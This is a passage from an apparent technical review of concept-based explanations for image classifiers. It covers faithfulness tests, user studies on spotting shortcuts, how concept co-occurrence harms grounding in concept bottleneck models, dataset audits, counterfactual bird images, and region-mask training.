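| ConceptSHAP's measure (one version) | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure ignores the importances, so it cannot detect that they are random. ConceptSHAP's measure trains an extra network to connect concepts to the output, and in this version the extra network did best when the explanation was meaningless.

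With SURF, Kumar and Ahuja compared seven extraction methods on a ResNet50 that recognises 101 kinds of object, allowing five concepts per class. Four of the results are:

| Method | Probability error | Surrogate picks the same class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |

A method can recover the predicted class nearly every time and still misstate the network's scores for the other classes. CRAFT's error is large partly because it finds concepts from images of one class, while SURF also applies them to images of every other class. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variation, and their definition doesn't make them suitable as weights in a sum. HU-MCD can reproduce a class score exactly, but only by including its remainder, which Kumar and Ahuja regard as uninterpretable.

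A low SURF error shows that the listed concepts and importances reproduce the output, but not that the concepts have the right names. The exact sums in *FaCT* have the same limitation. SURF also works only for the final layer, because in earlier layers the path from concepts to classes is not a simple sum.

### What people make of concept snippets

Even when an explanation is faithful, readers must name the concept from its snippets and judge whether it is a good reason for the prediction. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested this with 33 people and 60 railway scenes. A simulated AI labelled each scene as dangerous or not and showed five snippets of what it had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100 and wrote down what the concept was.

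Müller chose the snippets by hand. The person's relation to the tracks was the most relevant feature for danger, and their action was less relevant.

| Type of concept | Relation to tracks | Action | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | Same as in the scene | Same as in the scene | 62.8 |
| Generalising | Same | Varied | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | Same | The same wrong action in all five | 56.6 |
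| Wrong relation | Varied | Same | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | None | Varied; only something like clothing matched | 31.9 |

Participants rated an AI that recognises "being on the tracks", whether the person walks, stands or sits, below a more precise version that relies on walking. They rated it no differently from an AI that consistently identified the wrong action. Müller had expected people to value the more general AI because it should cope better with new scenes. Participants were much more sensitive to errors about the tracks than to errors about the action.

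Two findings matter for detecting shortcuts. When the snippets had only a surface feature such as red clothing in common, just 42% of the descriptions mentioned any surface feature, and some people simply wrote "person". Agreement with the AI's decision also had a large effect on ratings. Participants rated the AI at least as highly when they agreed with its decision but its concepts were irrelevant as when they disagreed but its concepts were precise. For scenes the AI called dangerous and safe, respectively, the average ratings were 44 and 51 in the first case and 41 and 33 in the second.

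Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, directly tested an irrelevant feature, the background. Fifty-nine people rated a simulated AI in 128 trials. In each trial, the person's distance from the tracks, direction and action, and the background, matched the scene in either all five concept images or only two or three. If the background matches in all five, the AI has probably used it, which should lower the rating.

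| Feature | Mean rating when it stayed the same | Mean rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The difference for the background was not significant, so participants did not penalise the AI for repeating it. When the distance varied, they preferred the repeated background. That is the pattern of a shortcut, in which an irrelevant feature replaces a relevant one. Of the 59 people, 40 rated the two kinds of background within 5 points of each other, 14 preferred repetition and 5 preferred variation. They had all been told in an instruction video that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other images.

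Müller and Klausing suggest that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked, judging whether a feature matters for danger instead of whether the AI has used it. Neither study used a real classifier or railway experts, who may interpret the same scenes differently. But the repeated backgrounds were exact copies of one place, whereas a real shortcut might be sunny weather or rural scenery, which would be harder to notice.

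### Which test to use when

For a suspected cue, the results favour changing the images before looking at any explanation:

1. Add the cue to images of other classes, remove it from images that have it, and count how often the prediction or concept score changes, compared with a control edit of similar size. This works for a blurred background as well as for a tag.
2. Collect real photographs that show the cue without the object, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with bird feeders.
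3. If the cue is visible, run TCAV with examples of it, for the class that the cue accompanies. TCAV gave few false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' tests and was the only explanation that led people to reject a shortcut model.
4. Use saliency maps to locate the cue, not to decide whether the network depends on it. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing them for images that contain the cue and for the class it accompanies. Maps of the same images from a model known to ignore the cue help to rule out a false alarm.

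Before researchers can test for an unknown cue, they need to suspect it. Ordinary test accuracy will not help them find it, since test images often contain the same shortcuts as the training images (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Concept extraction and software agents can both supply candidates. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes an AI agent that lists possible biases of a classifier, writes code for experiments on it, and revises the list according to the scores. A typical finding would be that a dog classifier gives higher scores to white dogs.

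Each candidate then goes through the four steps above. People who review snippets may do better with a list of irrelevant features to look for, such as background, weather and clothing, although neither railway experiment tested this. If SURF shows that the extracted concepts reproduce the class scores poorly, the shortcut may also lie in network behaviour that the concepts leave out, where reviewing snippets cannot reveal it.

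## Choosing images in which concepts vary separately

Detection tests reveal a misplaced concept only after a model has learned it, but developers can try to prevent the error by choosing training images in which each concept appears both with and without the others. Furby and colleagues tested this by varying the training data while keeping the design of the concept bottleneck model (CBM) unchanged.

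### The playing-card experiment

Each image shows three playing cards, which are the concepts, in a row on a random background, with varying size, rotation and position. The class is the rank of the hand in Three Card Poker, such as a pair or a flush. Every card labelled as present is visible, so wrong labels cannot explain any difference in the results. Furby and colleagues made three versions, each with 7,000 training images and 3,000 for validation:

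- Random cards: each image shows any 3 of the 52 cards. No card favours the company of another, but the classes are very uneven, with 5,191 high-card hands and 20 straight flushes in the training set.
- Poker cards: the six ranks are about equally common. Only 48 different straight flushes exist, so each one appears about 24 times in training, and some cards occur together more often than they would by chance.
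- Class-level poker cards: each rank has one fixed hand, and the six hands use only 11 different cards.

For each card concept, they computed a relevance map with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and measured what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct card. As a baseline, they trained the same network on poker cards without concept labels. An even spread over the three cards gives 33%, as Furby (2025) notes in *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis that includes a later version of the experiment.

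| Training data | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the right card |
|---|---|---|
| Random cards | 99.93% | Mostly 70% to 80% |
| Poker cards | 99.91% | Mostly 70% to 80% |
| Class-level poker cards | 99.99% | Low for most cards, high for three |
| Poker cards without concept labels | 50.25% | About 30% to 40% |

The version with the highest concept accuracy had the worst maps of the three CBMs. Results were as good with poker cards as with random cards, so the mild correlations from balancing the ranks did no visible harm.

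### Which cards the fixed hands separate

These are the six hands in the class-level version:

| Class | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥, 3♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣, 4♦, 4♠ |
| Straight | 3♥, 4♣, 5♦ |
| Flush | 4♦, 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣, 5♦, 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠, 5♦, 10♥ |

The Two and Four of Hearts always occur together, as do the Six and Nine of Diamonds, so no image shows one card of either pair without the other. The 2024 paper's table also lists the Three of Hearts in the straight, although its text says the Three always appears with the Two and Four. Furby corrects the text in the thesis.

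Each of the other seven cards has its own pattern of hands, so no single card could replace it without causing errors. Yet relevance was high for only three of them, the Four of Clubs, the Four of Spades and the Five of Clubs. The correlations between cards suggest why. If two concepts occur in shares pₐ and p_b of the images, and together in a share pₐ_b, their Pearson correlation is

r = (pₐ_b − pₐp_b) / √(pₐ(1 − pₐ) p_b(1 − p_b))

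With six equally common hands, the Five of Clubs occurs in 1/6 of the images and the Ten of Hearts in 1/3. They occur together in 1/6, which gives r = 0.63. The same calculation for every pair gives each card's closest companion:

| Card | Highest positive correlation with another card |
|---|---|
| 2♥ and 4♥ | 1.00 |
| 6♦ and 9♦ | 1.00 |
| 5♦ and 10♥ | 0.71 |
| 3♥ | 0.63 (with 2♥ and 4♥) |
| 4♦ | 0.63 (with 6♦ and 9♦) |
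| 5♣ | 0.63 (with 10♥) |
| 4♣ and 4♠ | 0.25 |

Furby and colleagues conclude that the model learned the right evidence for only two cards, the Four of Clubs and the Four of Spades, which also have the lowest correlations. The Five of Clubs is a doubtful case. Its map highlights the right card, but when the image shows the pair, the maps for the Five of Diamonds and the Ten of Hearts also highlight the Five of Clubs. In that hand, seeing the Five of Clubs is enough to know that the other two cards are there, and the network seems to use it as evidence of the whole hand.

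This pattern comes from 11 cards in a single set of hands, so it cannot establish how much correlation is too much. The class-level version also has far fewer cards and combinations than the other two, so the experiment does not separate the effect of correlation from the effect of low variety in general. The 2024 evidence also comes from maps. In the thesis, Furby adds removal tests that black out one card or all but one, and concludes that correlated concepts in the training data can make a concept score more sensitive to unrelated parts of the image.

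### The Oracle Impurity Score

If a model confuses two cards, the score for one may also contain information about the other. Furby and colleagues measured this with the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2023. It allows for the fact that some concepts predict each other even when every label is correct. The calculation has three steps:

1. For every pair of concepts i and j, train a small network to predict the true label of j from the true label of i. The resulting values of the area under the ROC curve (AUC) form the oracle matrix.
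2. Do the same with the model's score for i in place of its true label. These values form the purity matrix.
3. Measure the distance between the matrices. For k concepts,

OIS = (2/k) √(Σᵢⱼ (purityᵢⱼ − oracleᵢⱼ)²)

Suppose two concepts are unrelated, so each true label predicts the other with an AUC of 0.5. If the model's scores for the two concepts each predict the other concept's label, with AUCs of 0.7 and 0.6, the differences are 0.2 and 0.1, and the OIS is 0.22. A value of 0 means the scores predict the labels exactly as well as the true concepts do. A value of 1 means every score predicts every concept perfectly, although the true concepts are unrelated.

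The OIS was 0.21 for random cards, 0.19 for poker cards and 0.26 for class-level poker cards, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. The class-level models had the least pure scores, but the differences are small. Those models showed leakage between concepts, since the score for the Four of Clubs accurately predicted whether the Six and Nine of Diamonds were present, although the Four of Clubs never appears in the same hand as those cards.

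Furby and colleagues tested both models on poker cards, where some cards predict others. The random-card model was not trained on those correlations and did not reproduce them. Because the OIS counts both missing and extra information as impurity, the gap between random and poker cards does not mean that random cards are worse.

For the same reason, a low OIS is not evidence of grounding. In Furby's thesis, a CBM trained on the CUB bird photographs had the lowest OIS, 0.125. Yet its maps usually covered the whole bird, and with LRP the highest point was on average about 100 pixels from the correct part, in images 299 pixels wide. The birds' concept labels predict one another, so a model that reproduces those correlations gets a low OIS.

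### The same test on chest x-rays

Furby and colleagues repeated the comparison on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest x-rays. Its creators used software to extract 14 observations from radiology reports, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, or a support device like a pacemaker. Furby and colleagues used thirteen as concepts and the remaining one, "no finding", as the class.

The per-image version used all the x-rays. For the class-level versions, Furby and colleagues took the most common combination of three, four or five findings, so that the findings in each version always occurred together. The combination of three was lung opacity, pleural effusion and support devices. They compared Guided Grad-CAM maps with outlines drawn by two radiologists.

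In the class-level models, the maps for different findings were nearly the same. In the per-image model they differed clearly, but they did not consistently fall inside the outlines. With per-image labels, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline even for the best-placed finding. In the thesis, Furby reports 20% to 30% for the class-level models. Per-image labels did better than class-level labels for consolidation and atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung), but worse for lung opacity. The lung opacity result may be because a model that uses the same region for every finding will be right about the finding that is actually there.

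Several other differences between the versions could have produced these results. The full set has 223,414 training images, while the class-level versions have 44,974, 21,760 and 636 images in total. All models were trained for three passes through their data in batches of 14, so the model with the most images received about 48,000 weight updates and the one with the fewest received under 140. The class-level models also got 56% to 65% of the concept labels right on average, compared with about 75% for the per-image models.

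The x-ray labels were also less reliable than the card labels. When the software marked a finding as uncertain, Furby and colleagues counted it as present, so some x-rays carry labels for findings that nobody could see. This may be one reason the per-image maps were so much worse than the card maps. The x-ray experiment is consistent with the card experiment but is weak evidence that separating the concepts would fix a medical model. A fairer test would use class-level and per-image sets of equal size, with labels checked by a radiologist.

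### Auditing co-occurrence before training

When a dataset has concept labels, a developer can look for such problems before training a model. Furby computed the correlation between every pair of concepts in each dataset. On CUB the average was only 0.014, but some pairs were highly correlated, mostly those describing the same colour on different parts of the bird, such as brown underparts and a brown breast. Sizes, shapes and patterns were much less correlated with the other concepts.

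The average correlation between concepts is therefore of little use. The fixed poker hands have an average correlation of −0.097 even though two pairs of cards are inseparable, because most pairs never share a hand, which lowers the average. Even a moderate correlation between two concepts can mean that one never appears without the other, as with the Five of Clubs, which has a correlation of 0.63 with the Ten of Hearts but never appears without it. It is safer to count, for each pair of concepts, the images with both, only the first, only the second, and neither, and look for counts at or near zero.

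The 112 CUB attributes form 6,216 pairs, so the counting requires software. Some empty cells are harmless because the concepts exclude each other, as a blue crown and a yellow crown do. Checking only pairs misses rules that involve three concepts. In the fixed hands, for example, the Five of Clubs is present exactly when the Ten of Hearts is present and the Four of Spades is not.

These tables cover only what someone has labelled, and the background is often unlabelled. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) describes a way to audit a dataset that has class labels but no concept labels. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features to obtain a dictionary of recurring visual patterns. A language model describes each pattern for human readers, but the audit does not use these descriptions.

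ConceptScope then sorts the patterns for each class into three types. Target concepts are essential to the class, such as a turtle's shell. Context concepts are everything else, and bias concepts are the context concepts that are unusually strong in that class. To separate targets from context, the method hides the pattern, then hides everything except the pattern, and records how well CLIP matches each image to the class name:

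necessity = average of (match for the whole image / match without the pattern)

sufficiency = average of (match for the pattern alone / match for the whole image)

The alignment score is the mean of necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the match is 0.30 for a turtle photograph, 0.20 without the shell and 0.24 for the shell alone. The shell's necessity is then 1.5 and its sufficiency is 0.8, so its alignment score is 1.15. If the match is 0.29 without the beach and 0.12 for the beach alone, the beach's alignment score is 0.72. A pattern counts as a target if its score is far enough above the average for the class. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation is at least one standard deviation above that of the other context concepts.

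The audit found that about 75% of ImageNet's photographs of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. It also found necklaces on mannequins, and East Asian settings in the class "bridegroom". Classes in the datasets that Choi and Lim examined had an average of 2.45 bias concepts.

They validated the method in three ways:

- Detection: on six labelled datasets, the patterns identified objects, textures, backgrounds, facial attributes, emotions and actions with an average F1 of 0.72. Captions from two models that describe images reached 0.58 and 0.43. The weakest results were for emotions (0.55) and textures (0.57).
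- Location: on ADE20k, where people have outlined 150 kinds of object and scenery, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.399, compared with 0.302 and 0.098 for the captioning models' attention maps.
- Known biases: the researchers retrieved the ten images most strongly associated with each planted or annotated bias. All ten showed it on Waterbirds and CelebA, and 73% to 74% did on the harder NICO++ dataset, where the best earlier method reached 60% to 67%.

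The audit relies on CLIP to determine which concepts are essential. If CLIP associates turtles with sand, hiding the sand lowers the match, and the method could wrongly label the sand a target concept. The threshold for bias is also relative, so the method can still find a bias concept in a class with fairly even backgrounds. Choi and Lim acknowledge that the method finds only what CLIP represents and that its outlines are coarse. For medical images, they recommend training the autoencoder on that domain.

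A classifier may not use a bias that is present in its dataset. Choi and Lim divided ImageNet test images by how strongly they showed the target and bias concepts, then tested 34 classifiers on them. Accuracy was highest when both concepts were strong and lower when the target was strong but the bias was weak. Reliance on context would produce this pattern, but photographs in a typical setting may also be easier to classify for other reasons.

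### Images that differ in one attribute

An audit can show that no photograph separates two concepts, and sometimes such a photograph is impossible to take because, for example, no blue jay has a yellow crown. Rendered birds such as those in FunnyBirds can have any combination of parts, but these cartoons differ from the photographs a model was trained on. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an image generator to make realistic birds of known species with one attribute replaced.

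Asking the generator for a blue jay with a yellow crown usually produces an ordinary blue jay, because the generator has learned the same correlations as the classifier. Bader and colleagues' solution is to generate two images at once. The generator turns random noise into a picture by predicting and subtracting noise in many steps. Their method, Tied Diffusion Guidance, works as follows:

1. Start both pictures from the same noise. One prompt asks for a blue jay with a yellow crown and the other for any bird with a yellow crown, which the generator can draw easily.
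2. At each step, compare the predicted noise at every position. Where the two predictions are similar, replace both with their average. Where they differ most, leave them alone.
3. Average nearly everywhere at the start, then less and less, so that the pictures share an early layout but finish independently.
4. Keep the blue jay and discard the other picture.

For shapes and patterns, the second picture shows a species that has the desired attribute, such as a song sparrow for a cone-shaped beak.

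Most of the work went into filtering. Bader and colleagues selected 33 species whose generated pictures a bird classifier always recognised, and 45 attributes that a question-answering model could identify reliably. They generated 500 pictures for each of the 1,485 combinations, about 740,000 in all. From each combination, they kept the 50 pictures in which the question-answering model was most confident of the new attribute. Human annotators then checked samples and rejected attributes that were often wrong and birds that had changed too much. The final set has 38,400 pictures of 768 combinations, and the annotators judged 98.9% of its attribute labels correct. For the 17 attributes it shares with the usual CUB list, only 57.5% of CUB's per-image labels match its class-level labels.

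The last column below is the average of the two SUB scores, which is 50% for a model that guesses or always gives the same answer.

| Model | CUB concept accuracy | New attribute detected | Old attribute not reported | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 96.7% | 40.8% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Joint CBM | 96.9% | 34.3% | 54.0% | 44.2% |
| Independent CBM, per-image labels | 85.3% | 32.8% | 73.6% | 53.2% |
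| Joint CBM, per-image labels | 86.0% | 27.1% | 67.1% | 47.1% |
| Separate network for each concept | 79.4% | 0.4% | 100.0% | 50.2% |
| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 81.3% | 45.7% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
| People | 82.5% | 94.0% | 96.8% | 95.4% |

The standard CBMs did no better than guessing. For one blue jay with a yellow crown, the CBM predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay. The separate networks answered "absent" to almost everything, which made them seem to do well on the old attribute. Only the CEM scored clearly above 50%, and its design may not reliably give this advantage. Alshami and colleagues trained a CEM that got 96% of CUB's concept labels right but scored only 32.6% and 52.3% on the two measures.

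Training on far more images helped only partly. Bader and colleagues asked CLIP and five similar networks to choose one attribute from a group, such as one crown colour. The best network chose the new attribute in 46.8% of pictures, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The networks chose the old attribute, which was no longer there, in 18% to 27% of pictures.

Bader and colleagues selected species that a classifier trained on CUB could identify in generated pictures, so the pictures' artificial look does not stop networks from recognising the birds. Running the CBMs on generated birds with their normal attributes would show whether that look affects the concept scores. If a model detects the blue crown on an ordinary generated blue jay but misses a yellow crown on the altered bird, the new combination of attributes is more likely to have caused the error than the artificial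 look.

### Collecting, rebalancing and generating

Rebalancing is usually the easiest remedy, because it only changes how often each existing image appears in training. But it cannot separate the Two and Four of Hearts in the fixed hands, because copying images does not create a missing combination. When a combination is rare, rebalancing repeats the same few images, and the model may memorise them.

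It is also easy to balance the wrong quantity. With 750 beach photographs and 150 underwater ones, a developer could count each underwater turtle five times. But if beaches appear in only 2% of the photographs of other classes, a beach still strongly suggests a turtle. For the beach to be uninformative, it has to be equally common with and without turtles:

P(beach | turtle) = P(beach | no turtle)

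Meeting this condition may require more photographs of beaches without turtles, which a search for unusual turtle pictures would not supply.

Balancing one set of labels can create correlations in another. In the poker version, equalising the hand ranks meant repeating the few possible straight flushes, which linked neighbouring cards of the same suit. Furby and colleagues avoided this for the random-card models by training the CBM's concept predictor on random cards and its class predictor on poker cards, where all six ranks were common. With this independent training, the model identified 99.2% of the hands correctly. Joint training does not allow such a split because both parts learn from the same images.

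The same split offers a way to handle real correlations. An enlarged heart and a widened central area of the chest often appear on the same x-ray because both can reflect the size of the heart. A class predictor should use this correlation, but a concept predictor should not treat one finding as evidence for the other, because doing so can be dangerous. Furby gives the example of pacemakers, which often appear in patients with heart disease. A model that relies on pacemakers to detect heart disease will miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

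Even so, when a real correlation is broken, the model loses context that would help when a finding is hard to see, and its probabilities no longer match the frequencies in the clinic. If 5% of patients have a finding but half of the training images show it, a score of 0.5 from an otherwise accurate model corresponds to a probability of only 5% in the clinic. The developer can correct this by multiplying the odds by 0.05/0.95, but only if the real frequency is known and is the same everywhere the model is used.

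Collecting new photographs avoids the artificial look of generated ones and can supply rare combinations, such as turtles underwater or bird feeders without hummingbirds. It is slower, though, and can introduce a new cue. If all the photographs of a rare combination come from one camera or one hospital, the model can learn to recognise the source and treat those images differently.

The same risk is greater with generated images. Suppose a developer adds generated birds with striped chests to a set of real photographs, but no generated birds without stripes. Any trace of the generator then predicts "striped chest". Generating both kinds with the same method removes that cue. Replacing one part of a bird may also change more than one attribute, since a beak taken from a song sparrow can include some of the sparrow's head. Human checks catch obvious cases but miss patterns that only a network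 would detect.

Bader and colleagues used their pictures only to test models, so their results do not show whether training on such pictures would improve grounding. A developer who trains on them needs a separate test with real photographs, because a model could pass SUB by learning patterns specific to the image generator. Fully synthetic data give researchers more control for narrower questions about what causes a failure. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) offers benchmarks in which researchers choose the concepts and control the annotation quality, so they can trace a failure to either the data or the model's architecture.

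## Labelling what is visible and where

A photograph of a sparrow with a striped chest and no dark cap separates the two cues only if its label describes that particular bird. More detailed labels can also record which parts are out of view and where each concept appears. Each addition takes annotators more time, and some ambiguity remains even with all these details.

### What each kind of label adds

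Per-image labels break the link between species and concept when birds of the same species look different. A black tern with white underparts gets the label "white underparts", so a model that predicts the species' usual colours makes an error. But two concepts that appear in all the same photographs stay ambiguous, like the playing cards that always appear together. The labels also don't include a concept's location in the image.

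A "not visible" option removes the reward for guessing at hidden parts, and annotators no longer have to label them "absent". Yan and colleagues leave concepts without a usable label out of the training loss. In simplified form, for one image,

concept loss = Σ_c v_c ℓ_c / Σ_c v_c

where ℓ_c is the error on concept c, and v_c is 1 if the concept has a usable label and 0 if it does not. If the errors for the beak, the wing and a hidden tail are 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4, the loss is 1.0 with the tail and 0.3 without it. Yan and colleagues apply this rule when cropping cuts a labelled part out of the picture. The model still outputs a score for the hidden tail, though, and this photograph does nothing to stop the score from following the species.

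Certainty ratings let training give doubtful labels less weight. However, a single rating does not show whether a worker was unsure because the photograph was blurred or because they did not know the difference between red and rufous. CUB's scale makes this worse because "not visible" is its lowest grade, although a worker can be certain that a tail is hidden. Confident workers can also be wrong, and keeping only the most certain CUB answers hardly improved their agreement with the class-level labels.

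Having several people label each photograph can correct individual mistakes. If three annotators each make an error 10% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The vote doesn't help if all three misunderstand "rufous" in the same way. CUB's class-level labels came from a different kind of vote, which combined answers about different birds of the same class.

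The model can use part locations to match each concept to its part, and a missing location means that the part is hidden. CUB marks each location with a single point, which does not show the part's extent, so Yan and colleagues draw a square around it. The square's side is 12% of the bird's length for an eye, 25% for the tail and 32% for a wing. Of the 312 attributes, 34 describe the whole bird (for example, its size or main colour) and have no square.

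Region masks replace the square with an outline, which excludes the background and neighbouring parts. They still do not separate properties that fill the same outline, such as the colour and pattern of a wing.

### Defining classes by visible properties

Careful annotators will still disagree if a word does not tell them what to look for. Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao (2022), in *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification*, studied this problem in nine ImageNet categories of musical instruments, with 3,660 images. They found several kinds of confusion:

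- Some images show several objects but have only one label. People describe one photograph as a stage, while its ImageNet label is "electric guitar". An image labelled "koto", a Japanese stringed instrument, also contains a flute and a music stand.
- Some objects fit more than one label, such as an instrument that people call either a guitar or a bass. The label "dulcimer" covers two quite different instruments.
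- Some labels are simply wrong. One "acoustic guitar" is a birthday cake in the shape of a guitar.

By their criteria, about a third of the images were good examples of their category, well over half showed several objects, and 264 had the wrong label.

Their remedy comes from faceted classification, a method from library science that divides things by one characteristic at a time. Annotators first outline each object, then classify it by what they can see, and only then attach a word. Finally, each class gets a number that does not depend on any language. The classes for the instruments are:

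| Visible property | Class |
|---|---|
| Taut strings | Stringed instrument |
| Six strings | Guitar |
| Six strings, no input jack | Acoustic guitar |
| Six strings, input jack | Electric guitar |
| Three or four strings | Dulcimer |
| Thirteen strings | Koto |
| Keyboard | Keyboard instrument |
| Mouthpiece | Wind instrument |

The ninth class, "musical instrument", requires only some visible way of making sound. Each property must suit the purpose of the classification, and an annotator must be able to check it. The truss rod inside a guitar's neck can't be used because annotators can't see it. The hierarchy also must not skip levels, so "acoustic guitar" comes under "guitar", not directly under "stringed instrument".

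Giunchiglia and colleagues then gave 450 of the images to two groups of eight annotators. One group sorted them by visible properties and the other by the usual class names. For each class, the researchers counted how many images each annotator assigned to it and computed the standard deviation of these counts. They report an average of 8.0 for properties and 13.2 for names, a reduction of 39%. The plain averages of their figures for the individual classes are about 15.1 and 21.3, a reduction of 29%. Counts varied less with properties by either calculation, but annotators with similar counts may have chosen different images.

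Labelling visible properties most clearly helped people who did not know a word. Three of the eight annotators who used names put no image under "koto", while everyone in the other group found instruments with thirteen strings, even though some could not name them. Visible properties can still be hard to check. Annotators placed between 16 and 53 images under "thirteen strings", and one person apparently confused guitars with and without an input jack.

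The researchers also trained eight kinds of network on four sets of labels. Mean accuracy was 65% with ImageNet's labels, 72% with labels that ordinary annotators chose by name, 73% with labels they chose by visible property, and 75% with labels that experts chose by visible property. The test set had 143 images, so the difference between 72% and 73% is one or two images. The experiment did not test whether the networks used the strings. If every koto in the training set stood on a stage, a network could still use the stage to identify kotos, however precise the definition.

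### Training with region masks

EA-CBM, the model that Yan and colleagues trained with region masks, uses location labels directly. It starts with a CLIP network that divides the photograph into a 16 × 16 grid and describes each cell p with a list of features, F(p). Each concept c has a filter w_c and a constant b_c, which produce an evidence map e_c. The average of the map is the concept score s_c:

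e_c(p) = w_c · F(p) + b_c

s_c = (1/256) Σₚ e_c(p)

A linear layer predicts the class from these scores, so the map is part of the prediction and not an explanation added later. Besides the usual concept and class losses, training includes three losses that use the masks:

- Region-filter matching averages the features inside the mask into a vector r and compares r with every concept's filter. The loss is −log[exp(cos(r, w_c)/0.12) / Σ_d exp(cos(r, w_d)/0.12)], where cos is the cosine similarity. If r has a similarity of 0.6 with the correct filter and 0.5 with its only competitor, the correct filter gets a share of 70% and the loss is 0.36.
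- Spatial grounding rewards positive evidence inside the mask and penalises it outside. It averages the two areas separately, so a beak that covers 1% of the image counts as much as the other 99%.
- Matched perturbation hides the target region, then separately hides control regions on the same object. Its main term is log(1 + exp(0.25 − (D_target − D_control))), where D is the fall in the concept score. If the falls are 1.0 and 0.2, this term is 0.46. If both are 0.2, it is 0.83. Two further terms reward a fall for the target and penalise any change for the controls.

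The region losses start after four passes through the training data, and their weights rise over the next four. The trained model needs only the photograph as input.

The table gives the Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS), the share of cases in which a window around the map's peak reaches the right region. MonuMAI consists of photographs of building façades. The last three columns come from single runs. "5% masks" keeps all the concept labels, while "5% masks and labels" also limits the concept labels to the same images.

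| Dataset | Best earlier model | EA-CBM | No region losses | 5% masks | 5% masks and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS | 56.0% | 83.2% | 39.9% | 69.2% | 68.8% |
| Pascal-Part | 59.5% | 89.7% | 35.6% | 86.1% | 80.9% |
| MonuMAI | 64.5% | 91.0% | 49.2% | 78.1% | 67.9% |
| FunnyBirds | 88.2% | 99.4% | 33.2% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| CUB | 56.2% | 98.4% | 17.8% | 81.7% | 85.5% |
| CelebA | 91.3% | 99.9% | 64.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

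The full EA-CBM model scores between 8.6 points (CelebA) and 42.2 points (CUB) higher than the best earlier model. With masks and concept labels on only 5% of images, it still beats the best earlier model on every dataset, by 3.4 to 29.3 points, and its class accuracy stays within 1.6 points of the fully labelled version's. For CUB, 5% means 200 photographs, an average of one per species.

Region-filter matching accounts for most of the gain, and gives a CTS of 77% to 99.9% without the other two losses. Matched perturbation matters more for removal tests. With this loss, hiding the right part in CUB images lowered the concept score more than hiding a control did in 96% of cases, compared with 67% without it.

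Locating concepts better may reduce classification accuracy when the underlying network is weaker. With a smaller CLIP network, EA-CBM had the best CTS on CUB, 76.2%, but its species accuracy was only 54.3%, compared with 67.1% for a plain linear classifier on the same network and 68.9% for the best competing CBM.

### The right place and the right property

A filter can get a perfect location score without detecting its property. Suppose the filter for "yellow wing" responds equally to every wing. Its map always peaks on the wing, so its CTS is 100%. Average precision measures how well the filter's scores rank birds with the property above those without it. If 10% of the test birds have yellow wings, this filter's average precision is only about 10%.

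EA-CBM may fail in this way on CUB, where its average precision on the concepts is only about 32%, with or without the region losses. Noisy and rare labels also lower this figure, so it does not prove that the filters detect only parts. On MonuMAI, limiting masks and concept labels to 5% of images reduced concept precision from 81.5% to 47.2%, even though the maps were still in the right place more often than those of any earlier model.

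The matching loss can even be counterproductive when two properties share a region. If a wing is both brown and striped, the loss for "brown wing" treats the "striped wing" filter as a competitor, although both descriptions are correct. A removal test does not separate the two properties either, because hiding the wing removes both. Changing the wing's colour while keeping its stripes would test them separately.

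### Concept labels written by models

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes using GPT-3.5, a language model, to write the list of concepts for a CBM. One prompt is for the things most commonly seen around a class, which encourages background concepts that could become shortcuts. The method then removes near-duplicates and phrases longer than 30 characters. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it produced an average of 26 concepts per class and kept 17.

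*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* describes three ways to label images with such a list. A network such as CLIP can score how well each phrase matches the whole image, an object detector can look for what the phrase describes and draw a box around it, or a vision-language model can answer a question about it. These methods require very different amounts of computation. For 4,800 bird photographs and 112 concepts, CLIP processes each photograph and each phrase once, fewer than 5,000 items in all, while asking a vision-language model a separate question about every concept in every photograph takes about 540,000 questions.

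In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) compared the three approaches with reference labels. Precision is the share of the machine's positive labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true concepts it finds. Both figures here are averages that weight each possible answer equally. The Shapes3D dataset consists of computer-generated objects.

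| Labelling model | Shapes3D: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (matching) | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO (detection) | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA (questions) | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

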